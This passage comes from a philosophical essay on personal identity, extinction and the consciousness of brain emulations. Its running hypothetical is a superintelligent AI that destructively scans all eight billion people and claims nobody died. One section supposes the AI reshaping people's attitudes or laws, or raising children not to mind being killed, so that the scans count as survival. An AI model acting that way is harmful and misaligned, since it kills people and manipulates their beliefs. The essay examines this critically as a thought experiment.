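3. So if both transplants succeed, Ana's relation to Bea still contains everything that matters.
4. But if both succeed, Ana is not Bea.
5. Therefore, identity is not what matters in survival.

Rejecting the conclusion would lead to odd choices. Suppose that each transplant has an independent 60 percent chance of success, and Ana can ask for one or both. If she asks for one, she has a 60 percent chance of surviving. If she asks for both, there is a 48 percent chance that exactly one will succeed and a 36 percent chance that both will. Ana survives only if exactly one succeeds, so if she cared only about identity, she would ask for one transplant and have the surgeons discard the other half of her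 brain. Most of us would prefer the 84 percent chance that at least one woman wakes up with Ana's memories and plans.

If psychological continuity is what matters, and an emulation of Ana has it, something about as good as survival happens to her even if the scan kills her. It may still be true that all eight billion people would die, but they would no longer have the reason to dread it that they seemed to have. The position also avoids the puzzles about rivals and timing, because Ana's relation to an emulation stays the same if the AI starts a second one or leaves her brain alive for five more minutes.

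A serious objection is that Bea and Cleo each have half of Ana's living brain, while the emulation has only a record of it. Ana could agree that identity is not what matters, but hold that what matters is that enough of her brain goes on living and thinking. So the division case shows that two successors can both preserve what matters, but not that a computer can.

Parfit would reply by drawing on *The unimportance of identity*, which describes a person as an entity that has a body, thoughts and other experiences, and whose existence just consists in them. If he is right, once Ana knows what will happen to her body, her brain and her mental life, there is no further fact about her survival to worry about. She can only ask which of those facts she should care about. It is hard to see why she should care about keeping the particular cells if she values them for the thoughts they support.

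This reply challenges Ana's view but doesn't refute it, because she might care about the cells anyway. It also assumes that we already know all the relevant kinds of fact. Kent compares personal identity to fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, a careful thinker might have concluded that being a child's father consisted only of acting as the father and having others accept it. The discovery of DNA revealed a further fact, which many people now consider important and others don't. Kent thinks that a future theory of consciousness could similarly give us a reason to deny that a typical emulation is the person whose brain it copies, although no discovery could logically refute Parfit's criterion. If scientists developed such a theory only after the scan, it would be too late to act on it.

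### People, species and culture

The word "humanity" can refer to the people now alive, to the species *Homo sapiens*, or to the culture and projects that people share. These can end separately. Normally, the people now alive all die while the species and its culture continue. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines successive human generations that don't know earlier ones existed, so the species continues but its culture keeps starting again from nothing. Uploading everyone would instead end the species and keep most of the culture.

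A destructive scan of everyone would end *Homo sapiens*, whichever view of survival is correct. Gradual replacement would end the species more slowly, since bodies with artificial brains might stay alive for decades and perhaps have children. A non-destructive scan would end the species only if the AI then disposed of the bodies.

Theories of survival disagree about whether the existing people would cease to exist. Everyone would survive if psychological continuity is enough, but not if people are animals or brains. On Weber's view, the scan would kill them, but slow replacement need not. On Parfit's view, they may all cease to exist without losing what matters in survival.

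Culture could continue even if the emulations were not the same individuals as the people they replaced, because it has always passed from one person to another. New individuals could still speak Portuguese or finish an incomplete proof. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) collects the cultural losses that philosophers have feared from extinction, including singing, jokes, friendship and the chance to complete a scientific theory of the universe. Günther Anders said that the dead would die a second time, because nobody would remember them. The emulations could prevent nearly all of these losses if they feel something. They would still lose whatever depends on having a living body, and farming and childbirth might survive only as reenactments.

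### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which a species disappears, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The distinction is like that between dying and being dead, and a person can dread either without dreading the other. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, illustrates the distinction with Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that leaves survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second prevents everything that later generations would have done and enjoyed.

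Equivalence views, as Torres calls them, hold that extinction is bad only insofar as the process of going extinct is bad. On these views, if everyone freely decided not to have children, the end of the species would not be bad. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications. It implies that the loss of *Homo sapiens* adds nothing to the case against the AI, so the judgment depends entirely on whether the scan cuts lives short. If continuity theorists are right, the scan cuts no lives short and nothing bad need have happened, but if Olson is right, it cuts short eight billion lives. A sudden scan would at least spare people the despair of knowing that the end was coming, which Torres counts as an additional harm of extinction. Someone who agrees with Epicurus that death can't harm the person who dies might find nothing wrong with an instant, painless death.

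Further-loss views also count what the world lacks once we are gone. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Many people who hold such views care about the number of happy lives in the future, and they might welcome uploading. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth over the next ten million years. The corresponding estimate for digital people throughout the reachable universe is at least 10⁵⁸. Anyone who adds up lives this way and thinks digital lives are worth living could regard the scan as a terrible event followed by an enormous gain.

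Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though most of them oppose killing anyone to achieve this. Those with environmental motives might welcome uploading because it would free up farmland. But David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, would presumably object both to killing everyone and to creating eight billion new minds.

Whether uploading everyone would count as human extinction is also disputable. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, calls the permanent disappearance of our species "terminal extinction", and "final extinction" if it also leaves no successors. A third kind, "normative extinction", occurs if the successors lack something they ought to have. On these definitions, the scan causes terminal but not final extinction. Torres uses the terms differently in the discussion under Daily Nous'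 *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, where "terminal extinction" means that there are no successors, and "phyletic extinction" means that *Homo sapiens* has become a new species.

Some philosophers define "humanity" so broadly that it would be extinct only if no suitable successors remained. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants with at least our moral status, biological or not. Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". As Torres points out, a superintelligent AI would itself meet Bostrom's definition, so humanity would count as having survived even if the AI killed everyone and made no emulations. People who want to prevent human extinction may therefore be trying to prevent very different outcomes.

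### Successors with better lives

Some people look forward to our replacement, though the two views described here are more hopes than arguments. Torres quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century", and attributes to Google co-founder Larry Page the view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that we should eventually let our species die out and leave the Earth to our artificial descendants. His main premise is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we would have to sacrifice comparatively little, even if this changes who will exist. He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait we choose, including consciousness, and to leave out aging, cruelty and desires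 that nothing could satisfy. He also thinks that such creatures could use the planet's resources better than we do.

Shiller defends the premise by considering what is wrong with harming the future. Most people think that we shouldn't enrich ourselves by overheating the planet. But a different climate policy would lead to different people being born, so those who suffer from ours will owe their existence to it, and we can't object that it has made them worse off. Our objection seems to be that we have brought about worse lives when we could have brought about better ones. Shiller doesn't see how we could accept this and deny that we have a similar reason to bring about lives much better than human ones.

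He also answers people who think that our flaws give life its depth. He argues that it would be remarkable luck if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could include any flaws that turned out to be good for their creatures. If we tried to perfect ourselves instead, we would have to work with bodies that were not designed for easy repair and would still need a lot of food and space.

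Shiller's argument would not excuse the AI in our story. He rules out replacing people by force or asking anyone to commit suicide, and he wants humanity to dwindle comfortably over generations. Killing eight billion people would do far more harm than his argument allows. By his reasoning, the only advantage emulations have over biological people is that they needn't age. A faithful emulation would keep human flaws such as jealousy, and Shiller thinks it will be easier to build new minds than to repair human ones. If the AI accepted his reasoning after uploading everyone, it would have a reason to let the emulations die out too and use their computers to run happier minds.

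### What the species could matter for

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, considers a world in which all of us have uploaded our minds to machines that make discoveries, feel emotions and flourish. She concludes that humanity would have ended. For her, humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She doesn't think the species alone is enough, because if a virus took away everyone's ability to reason, *Homo sapiens* would still exist, but most of what we care about in humanity would be gone.

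Finneron-Burns recognizes that she has to explain why the bodies matter. Frick's defense of humanity's value for its own sake doesn't obviously help, because the special features he lists are capacities that emulations would share, such as language, moral sensitivity and the appreciation of art. She appeals instead to Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe who composes the symphonies, it can matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

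Kinship is a better reason to prefer humans to Shiller's creatures than to prefer them to emulations. If the AI had uploaded only Ana, her brother might well feel closer to her emulation than to a stranger with a body. A more promising argument starts from Samuel Scheffler's observation, which Torres quotes, that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last. Someone who loves a painting won't burn it in exchange for a slightly better one. Someone who values the human species could refuse Shiller's exchange for the same reason, without believing humans are the best possible creatures.

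Shiller compares attachment to our species to biases in favor of one's own race or sex. But racial bias wrongs people who exist, and we don't wrong merely possible creatures by declining to create them. The comparison would be fair if someone used their love of the species as an excuse to mistreat emulations that were already running.

People can object to the eight billion deaths without valuing the species. They can say that Ana had a life of her own and the AI took it from her. Her successors' happiness doesn't compensate her, even if they are happier than she was. Parfit's is the only argument for accepting replacement on which Ana herself gets anything, and it applies only if her successor is an emulation of her rather than a stranger.

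## The view that survival depends on convention or attitude

Defenders and critics of uploading usually agree that one side must be wrong about whether Ana survives the scan. A few philosophers deny this. Like Parfit, they think there is no further fact about her survival to find. Some conclude that the question has no answer, while others think it has one that Ana or her community helps to determine.

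### Two meanings of "same person"

Sider (2001), in *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis*, argues that there is probably no answer. He starts from a theory of how words get their meanings. Imagine a community that can't tell gold from fool's gold and would call both "gold". Their word plausibly still means gold, because gold is a natural kind and fits most of what they say. Meaning therefore depends partly on how people use a word and partly on how natural the available meanings are. Applied to persons, the argument runs as follows:

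1. Talk of the same person has two candidate meanings, one based on psychological continuity and one on bodily continuity.
2. Neither fits our use of the words better than the other.
3. Neither is more natural than the other.
4. No third candidate does as well as these two.
5. Use and naturalness together determine meaning.
6. Therefore, nothing makes either candidate the right one, and there is no fact about which criterion is correct.

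In support of premise 2, Sider notes that people say "Grandpa is gone" after a death, but also "There's Grandpa, there in the casket." Asked which is literally true, they tend to say that in a sense it is Grandpa and in a sense it isn't. Sider also uses a story by Bernard Williams, in which an experimenter moves A's memories into B's body and then tortures A's body. A might feel lucky to have escaped. But suppose the experimenter tells A that he will be tortured tomorrow, after his memories are wiped and replaced with someone else's. A would be terrified, and the news about his memories would hardly help. The AI could also describe its scan in two ways, telling Ana either that she will wake up in a simulated world or that it will slice up her brain and start a program that remembers being her.

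On premise 3, Sider thinks that ranking one kind of continuity above the other would be like claiming that Victorian houses form a more natural kind than Tudor ones. A possible third candidate, on which someone survives if either kind of continuity holds, conflicts with people's judgments about the second version of Williams's story. People who hear it think that A stays in his old body and doesn't move to the new one.

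Premise 1 is the easiest to resist. It is true if, for example, persons are series of stages, as Lewis thought, and any series of stages makes up an object. One object in Ana's chair would then end at the scan, and another would continue in the computer. Olson believes that there is only one thinker in the chair. If he is right, we can point to that thinker and ask how long it will last. Sider accepts that this question may have a definite answer, and he says the same about the view that each of us is a soul. He is also tentative about premise 2, because someone may yet invent a thought experiment that decides the matter.

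If the argument succeeds, the AI's announcement that nobody has died is neither true nor false, and the same applies to the reply that everyone has died. That wouldn't tell Ana whether to be afraid. Parfit (1993) reached a similar conclusion about dividing a brain: the patient can ask what will happen to her, but the question has no answer. Ana can't use her fears to decide either, because in Williams's story A's fear changes with his opinion about who will suffer.

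The philosopher Matti Eklund has written about how theories of identity can fail to match what we ought to care about. According to Kovacs's *Self-made People*, Eklund uses the term "self-concern relativism" for the view that the proper object of our self-concern is to some extent up to us. Someone who accepts both this view and Sider's argument could tell Ana that she would be making no factual mistake whether or not she cared about the emulation as herself.

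### Two neighbors

On the same morning, the same machine will scan two neighbors, Ruth and Joan, and destroy their brains. Ruth regards her emulation as her future, so she is looking forward to a simulated garden and is nervous about her first day there. Joan regards hers as a stranger who will have her memories, and she has said goodbye to her friends. The two women agree about how the machine works, and neither believes in souls.

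Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, in *Conativism about Personal Identity*, discuss a similar pair who disagree about teletransportation. They find it hard to see what the two could be disagreeing about, and propose that each is right about herself. They call their view conativism, after conative attitudes such as desire and anticipation. On this view, the scan kills Joan partly because of how she feels about the future, whereas we would normally say that she dreads the scan because it will kill her. A relation counts as survival for someone because she wants it to connect her to past and future people. For Ruth that relation is psychological continuity, and for Joan it is bodily continuity. The account would be circular if anticipating an experience meant expecting it to happen to oneself, so they treat anticipation as a basic way of thinking, feeling and imagining. They agree with Sider that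 no one relation is correct for everybody, but they think there is usually an answer in each case.

This is the individual version of the view, which Miller, in *Assessor Relative Conativism*, distinguishes from a community version that the philosopher Stephen White has defended. On the individual version, survival depends on the relation around which a person organizes her own anticipation, dread, pride, guilt and concern for her future. On the community version, it depends on the relation around which her society organizes practices such as holding people responsible for crimes and recognizing them as the same individuals.

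Suppose the neighbors' town lets emulations keep the houses, debts and marriages of the people it has scanned. On the community version, both women survive, even though Joan expects to die. If the town instead treats emulations as newcomers, both die, even though Ruth is looking forward to her garden. On the individual version, Ruth survives and Joan dies in either town. Growing up in a particular town could still shape Joan's attitudes and so affect whether she survives, but only the attitudes she ends up with would count.

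Braddon-Mitchell and Miller object that the community version can separate survival from everything a person cares about. They imagine a man whose concern for his future depends on psychological continuity, and who wants doctors to donate his organs if he permanently loses his mental life. An accident causes this loss, but his family keeps his body alive, visits it and reads to it. If social practices determine whether he survives, he has survived, although nothing he wanted from survival remains. Miller reports another option, that survival is indeterminate when the individual and the community disagree.

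In *Diachronic Self-making*, Kovacs sides with the individual for a different reason. When we say "you", we mean to refer to whatever is thinking of itself as "I". Kovacs's example is a tiny alien that controls an insect-like shell from inside. If people have been calling the shell "you" and then discover the alien, they should start using "you" for the alien, but the alien needn't start using "I" for the shell. So if Joan and her town disagree about what she is, the town should defer to her.

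The community version is more attractive as an account of what others owe the emulations. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller allow for two senses of "same person", one for a person's concern about her own future and one for social practices. A court could then hold Joan's emulation responsible for Joan's mortgage without implying that Joan had anything to look forward to. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller leave open how far a society should make its practices match the individual's own view. The AI's announcement seems to address the personal question, which a law about mortgages can't settle.

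It is also unclear what Ruth and Joan should say about each other. On the usual individual version, Ruth's attitudes determine for everyone whether she survived, so Joan would be mistaken to mourn her. The AI's announcement would be false if even one person felt as Joan does, and the death toll would depend on how many did. Miller prefers a version on which the truth of a claim about survival depends on who assesses it. "Ruth survived" would then be true when Ruth assesses it and false when Joan does, and "nobody has died" would have no single truth value.

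### Whether expecting to survive can make it so

It can seem like magic that Ruth survives because she expects to, since nobody survives a fall from a cliff that way. Conventionalists can answer that attitudes only determine which of the relations that already hold count as survival. After a fatal fall, nobody has the victim's memories, so there is no one whom an optimistic attitude could make count as the victim. After the scan there is an emulation, and the dispute is about whether its relation to Ruth counts as survival.

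Kovacs explains the selection by assuming an object exists for every distribution of matter over space and time. In his version of the teletransporter story, an object he calls Perisher ends in the machine, and another he calls Survivor continues after it. Both exist whatever anyone believes. The traveler's beliefs determine only which of them "I" refers to, namely the one that makes the most of those beliefs true. Kovacs describes the result as "a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy". If Ruth expected to survive only because someone had lied to her about how the scanner worked, however, that belief would not count, because it would rest on misleading empirical evidence. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's *How to Be a Conventional Person* (2004) defends a more radical position, on which persons themselves exist only if the relevant conventions do.

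On Kovacs's version, a person's plans can determine which of two copies she is. Suppose Ruth is in medical school and the AI makes two emulations of her, one of which qualifies as a doctor while the other drops out to paint. If her plans were serious enough to justify believing that she would become a doctor, Kovacs would say that, other things being equal, Ruth is the doctor, even if she didn't know there would be copies. This gives an answer where the closest-continuer theory has a tie, but it makes Ruth's survival depend on which emulation qualifies as a doctor.

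The overlapping objects make Ruth and Joan less different than they seemed. Whatever each woman's attitude, a Perisher with her thoughts ends at the scan and a Survivor with her thoughts continues. Kovacs allows that both may be persons. He can reply that countless such objects end every minute and we don't call it a massacre. But then it is hard to see why Joan's end should be a tragedy, if she differs from those other objects mainly in being the one her word "I" refers to. Kovacs admits that we may have moral obligations to these overlapping thinkers that our ordinary practices violate. For example, when someone spends an afternoon on a dull chore, some of them exist only during the chore and never enjoy its benefits.

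Braddon-Mitchell and Miller limit which attitudes can count. A fully informed and rational person could not anticipate being a dustbin, because there is nothing it is like to be one. For the same reason, Ruth's attitude could not save her if emulations had no experiences. Within these limits, they think fundamental desires are neither rational nor irrational. They also point out that people can't choose what to anticipate. If Joan learned about conativism on the morning of the scan, she couldn't save herself by deciding to look forward to the garden.

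People who haven't made up their minds are a harder case. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller describe Freddie, whose feelings about teletransportation change with whichever philosophy lecturer she heard last. She wonders whether she is right to care about the person who will step out of the machine. They concede that this seems a sensible question, and that her concept of a person may be the concept of someone she *should* care about in a certain way. But they think nothing in the world settles whom she should care about, so she ought to revise her concept and go by whom she does care about. That is reasonable if they are right that there are no deeper facts. However, Freddie wanted to know whether to be afraid, and their view makes that depend on whether she already is.

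A critic might say that Braddon-Mitchell and Miller have changed the subject. Bělohrad (2015), in *Subjective Theories of Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, argues that it is unclear what philosophers who make identity depend on attitudes mean by "personal identity", since standard theories are about numerical identity. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller would accept part of this because they doubt that numerical identity holds across time. An animalist could agree with everything they say about Ruth's hopes and still insist that Ruth is dead.

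### Before the scan or after it

A faithful emulation of Joan would start with Joan's opinions, so it would believe that Joan had died that morning and that its own life had just begun. But suppose that after a month among cheerful neighbors, it comes to think that it has been Joan all along.

Kovacs would say Joan and the emulation are both right. Before the scan, Joan's "I" referred to something that was about to end. A month later, the emulation's "I" refers to something that was in Joan's chair before the scan. The emulation's change of mind doesn't alter the past, because both objects existed anyway. The emulation would be mistaken only if it thought it had once wrongly expected to die, since Joan's expectation was about something else.

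Braddon-Mitchell and Miller hold that each stage of a life has its own attitudes, which settle who counts as the same person from that stage's point of view. Joan has no future from her point of view, although from the emulation's point of view, its past includes her. Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, imagines a Walter Mitty who is dull by day and really does fight crime at night. As Kovacs describes the case, the nighttime Mitty remembers the daytime one, who knows nothing about the crime-fighting. Sider argues that one of them can then be the same person as the other without the reverse being true.

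The AI therefore couldn't prove Joan's survival by asking her emulation once it had settled in. But if Joan had wanted, before the upload, to let whoever woke up decide whether she had survived, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller would count the emulation's attitudes, because she had deferred to them in advance.

Attitudes can also change long before a scan. Suppose that Joan was enthusiastic about uploading at 20 and changed her mind at 50. The emulation continues her life relative to her attitudes at 20, but not relative to her attitudes at 50. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that there is no fact about who the person is except relative to a stage and its attitudes. This is consistent, but an AI that had to count deaths would need to know which stage's attitudes to use.

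### Changing people's attitudes first

An optimizer aiming to minimize deaths that accepted the individual version would have a reason to turn people like Joan into people like Ruth before scanning them. If it accepted the community version, it could change laws and customs instead, and Joan's objections need not matter.

Conventionalists stress that such changes would be difficult. *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* contrasts the practices that concern persons with conventions in David Lewis's sense, where it doesn't matter which way people settle the question. A country could easily have chosen to drive on the other side of the road, but Braddon-Mitchell and Miller say that our psychology and evolutionary history may have left little room for very different practices concerning persons. Still, this difficulty would do little to stop an AI that can scan eight billion brains from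 changing those practices.

Kovacs could exclude some methods of changing people's beliefs. When he says that the future doctor is Ruth, he assumes that her belief about her career didn't come from brainwashing. But his formal requirement concerns only empirical evidence, which he says doesn't include philosophical reasoning. If the AI gave everyone an honest and very persuasive course on personal identity, the resulting beliefs would seem to meet this requirement. For Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, even brainwashing might work, because they rule out only attitudes that depend on ignorance or faulty reasoning, and a new fundamental desire installed overnight need not involve either.

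Their better reply is that the AI can't change the attitudes Joan has already had. Suppose it changes her attitudes on Monday night and scans her on Tuesday. She survives the scan according to the attitudes she has on Tuesday. But according to those she had on Monday, she survives the night, because her body does, and then dies on Tuesday. The AI has made sure that nobody objects at the moment of the scan, but it hasn't given Joan what she wanted on Monday.

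That reply is less help with people whose attitudes the AI shapes from childhood, since they have no earlier view for the AI to override. The AI could raise a generation to anticipate the experiences of one particular emulation, run only that emulation, and destroy everyone else. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller consider whether Freddie could survive as her girlfriend Felicity. They answer that Freddie probably cares about Felicity without anticipating Felicity's experiences, and say only that "things are more complicated" if she does anticipate them. It would be more natural to say that the AI had taught people not to mind being killed and then killed nearly all of them. A conventionalist who agreed would have to let survival depend on how people acquired their attitudes, and then explain why an AI's teaching disqualifies an attitude when a parent's or a philosophy lecturer's doesn't.

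## Whether an emulation would be conscious

Ruth's optimism about surviving the scan could be right only if her emulation is conscious. By the philosopher Thomas Nagel's test, that means there is something it is like to be the emulation. Most other favorable views of the scan also depend on this. A continuity theorist expects someone to wake up in the simulated world. Someone who thinks the scan kills everyone can still take comfort in the eight billion new people who might enjoy their lives. If the emulations feel nothing, the scan leaves no survivors or successors, and human experience ends that day.

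If the emulations weren't conscious, nothing the AI ordinarily measures would show it. They would go to work, quarrel with their neighbors and report as much satisfaction as before. Joan's town could let her emulation keep the house, but it couldn't make the emulation conscious by passing a law. The neuroscientist Anil Seth assumes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that whether something is conscious is a matter of fact, which social or linguistic consensus doesn't determine.

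### Fading qualia

The best-known argument that emulations would be conscious is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Chalmers argues that two systems with the same functional organization have the same qualia, which are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. A description of a system's functional organization lists its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on the system's inputs. It must be detailed enough to determine all of the system's behavior, but it leaves out what the components are made of.

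Many people find it hard to believe that an emulation would be conscious. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could in principle reproduce the organization of a brain, and he thought it bizarre that a group mind would result. Chalmers replies that a hundred billion neurons do produce a mind, which seems equally odd.

The hundred-month surgery on Dave assumed that he would stay conscious. To defend that assumption, Chalmers supposes the opposite and looks for trouble:

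1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon system with exactly Dave's functional organization, has no experiences.
2. A series of systems leads from Dave to Robot, in which chips that do the same job replace more and more of his neurons.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. It is very implausible that it vanishes suddenly.
5. It is very implausible that it fades.
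6. Therefore, Robot probably has experiences after all.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron with a chip could take Dave from a vivid scene to no experience at all. Surgeons could then switch his experience on and off by swapping the neuron and chip back and forth. Chalmers says no known law of nature contains a jump like this.

Chalmers argues against fading by describing Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms because his brain does everything Dave's would do, but he experiences a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise when he hears only a distant rumble. He is rational, attentive and conscious, but he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks we have good reason to doubt that a conscious being's judgments could differ so much from its experience.

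The philosopher John Searle suggested that such a patient might realize he was going blind and want to cry out, but hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that the horrified thought has nowhere to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips are having the thought. This is a good answer unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works.

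### Dancing qualia

The argument about fading doesn't rule out that Robot might be conscious but see blue where Dave sees red, because nobody in the series would have to be badly wrong about his experiences. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument. If we move from Dave to Robot by replacing a tenth of the brain at a time, some step must change the color noticeably, since ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue. Suppose surgeons build the silicon circuit for that step, install it in Dave's head as a backup, and add a switch that puts either circuit in control.

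Each time they flip the switch, Dave's experience of the apple on his desk changes from red to blue or back again. He notices nothing, though he is looking straight at it, because the two circuits affect the rest of his brain in the same way. Chalmers considers this even harder to accept than fading qualia. He adds that if our qualia could depend on such details of construction, the constant molecular changes in our brains might be altering them now without our noticing.

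Chalmers limits the circuit to a small part of the brain because replacing half the brain might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. The argument is harder to apply if the AI ran emulations a million times faster than brains, because nobody could connect such a fast circuit to a living brain. Chalmers replies that a slowed-down version could be connected, so a critic would have to say that speed alone changes experience, which Chalmers finds arbitrary.

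So far the argument covers brains made of chips, but an emulation on a server is a program. Chalmers extends the argument to programs by imagining tiny people who take over the work of the neurons. These workers then hand their jobs to one another, keeping notes on what each neuron would be doing, until one worker does everything. If the causal organization is still the same, he thinks the system still has the experiences, although the worker doesn't.

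### Where these arguments can fail

Both arguments assume that a functional duplicate of a neuron is possible. Chalmers says his principle would still hold if silicon couldn't do what a neuron does, because it applies only to systems that share the brain's organization. But then the AI couldn't rely on the principle to conclude that emulations that only approximate that organization would be conscious.

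Even if duplicates are possible, the argument about fading may not succeed. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers now considers it the stronger of the two, and offers a way for experience to end without vanishing suddenly or fading. Suppose that consciousness is essentially a pattern of activity in a brain. Halfway through the series, it is unclear whether the mixture of cells and chips in Joe's head still counts as a brain, so it is indeterminate whether he has Dave's full, vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have a fainter one. Similarly, if someone gradually replaced the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, it would at some point be unclear whether the statue was still a bronze of Aristotle, but it would never be a bronze of someone else.

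A problem arises if surgeons start with the neurons that handle vision. Joe would presumably still hear the crowd but see nothing, while insisting that he could see the game. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that activity in one part of the brain produces experience only as part of a larger whole, so that Joe can't lose his sight and keep his hearing. He must also assume that consciousness has borderline cases, and he calls both assumptions controversial. His reply shows that a critic can consistently reject the argument, but it gives little independent reason to think that Robot feels nothing.

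### Searle and the simulated storm

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that running a program is never enough by itself to produce thoughts that are about something. In his example, a man who reads no Chinese looks up incoming questions in a rulebook and copies out the replies it prescribes. The replies are excellent, but he has no idea what the conversation is about. The man does everything a computer would do in running the program, so Searle concludes that the computer wouldn't understand either. Brains do produce thought, so he infers that anything else that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's.

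Chalmers would answer that the man only keeps the system going, so we can infer little about the whole from his ignorance. Searle's conclusion is also about understanding, and a creature could presumably feel pain without understanding much. An emulation is also a physical process in a machine, not just a program, and Searle allows that a machine with the right causal powers could think. He doesn't identify those powers, so we can't use his argument to determine whether a particular server has them.

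A popular form of the objection compares the emulation with a simulated storm. As Seth remarks, nothing gets wet in a weather-forecasting computer. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator does add, because adding is a kind of computation. The comparison with a storm therefore works only if consciousness is not a kind of computation, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to say what an emulation would need. They concede that its states must be real differences in the machine that affect how it responds when someone disturbs it, not just states that an observer can interpret as those of a program. One would also have to know how every relevant part responds when someone changes any other part. Matching a brain's inputs and outputs isn't enough, since a table listing the right reply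 to every possible history of inputs could do that.

If consciousness depends only on this kind of organization, an emulation organized this way is conscious. Kanai and Ma argue persuasively that anyone who denies that an emulation is conscious should say which structure it lacks. They don't prove that consciousness depends only on organization, and they don't claim that today's computers qualify.

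### The causal structure of the hardware

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives a specific answer. Its founder, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts with the essential properties of experience and asks what a physical system must be like to have them. According to the theory, the system's parts must constrain one another's possible past and future states in a way that would be lost if the system were divided. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures, roughly, how much is lost under the division that makes the least difference. If two switches each copy the other's last position, cutting the influence in either direction loses something. If switch A controls switch B but B has no effect on A, cutting the influence from B to A loses nothing, so Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for any system in which signals travel only forward.

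In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied integrated information theory (IIT) to pairs of systems built from simple on-off units. One system in each pair was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other exactly. They found that, according to IIT, the two could perform the same function without having the same experience, whatever that function was. They conclude that a digital computer could reproduce our behavior, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without reproducing our experience.

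In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch had already suspected that a computer simulating a brain would break down into many fragments with low Φ, because each component of a digital circuit connects directly to few others. The hardware's Φ might not be exactly zero, but whatever the fragments felt would not be what Ana feels. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that the computer's software makes no difference to this result, but it allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

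On this theory, the AI's choice of hardware could determine whether human experience continues. The emulations might have rich experiences if the AI built a physical chip for every neuron and connected the chips as the neurons had been connected, but they would have almost none if it ran them on ordinary servers. The emulations would behave the same way on either hardware, so an AI that evaluated them only by their behavior would have no reason to build the special chips.

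Supporters of IIT could therefore agree with Chalmers that Dave survives as a brain of chips, but disagree with him about the stage at which one worker takes over all the jobs. The problem about fading then returns, because the system's experience would have to fade or vanish at that stage while its reports stayed the same. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses the gradual replacement of neurons to criticize IIT's rejection of functionalism.

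The theory's claim about computers is also hard to test. A forward-only system can in principle perform any function that a system with loops can, so a system with zero Φ could do everything a conscious person does. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses the objection that if someone could make a system unconscious without changing its outward responses, the mechanisms it lost couldn't be needed to explain the data. Supporters can answer that the theory was never meant to explain outward responses. Still, Findlay and colleagues' result is only as credible as IIT, since they used the theory to decide which systems have experiences.

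### Whether consciousness requires life

Biological naturalists think the emulation lacks life. Seth uses the term "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. The interview page *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* quotes him as saying that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation".

Seth's positive case starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its errors. Some of these predictions concern the body and mainly serve to control it, for instance by keeping blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks that emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well this regulation is going. Even single cells stay alive by constantly rebuilding the material they are made of. A computer doesn't produce itself in this way, so if experience depends on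 that process, simulating Ana's hunger on a server would not make anything feel hungry.

Seth also doubts that anyone could replace neurons with functional equivalents. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons and passes freely through cell membranes. An artificial neuron would have to detect it in too many places to be feasible. Other researchers found that some neurons may fire partly to prevent a buildup of damaging chemicals, so their signals are hard to separate from their metabolism. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that differences like these would change how a partly silicon brain worked and behaved. If they did, Chalmers's argument wouldn't apply, because Joe wouldn't share Dave's organization.

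Derek Shiller's case for artificial successors assumes that they can be conscious, but he has raised a related doubt. According to Seth, Shiller argues that a system's parts must play their roles through their own causal powers, since otherwise the water in a bucket might briefly count as a mind. He thinks current neural network models don't meet this requirement.

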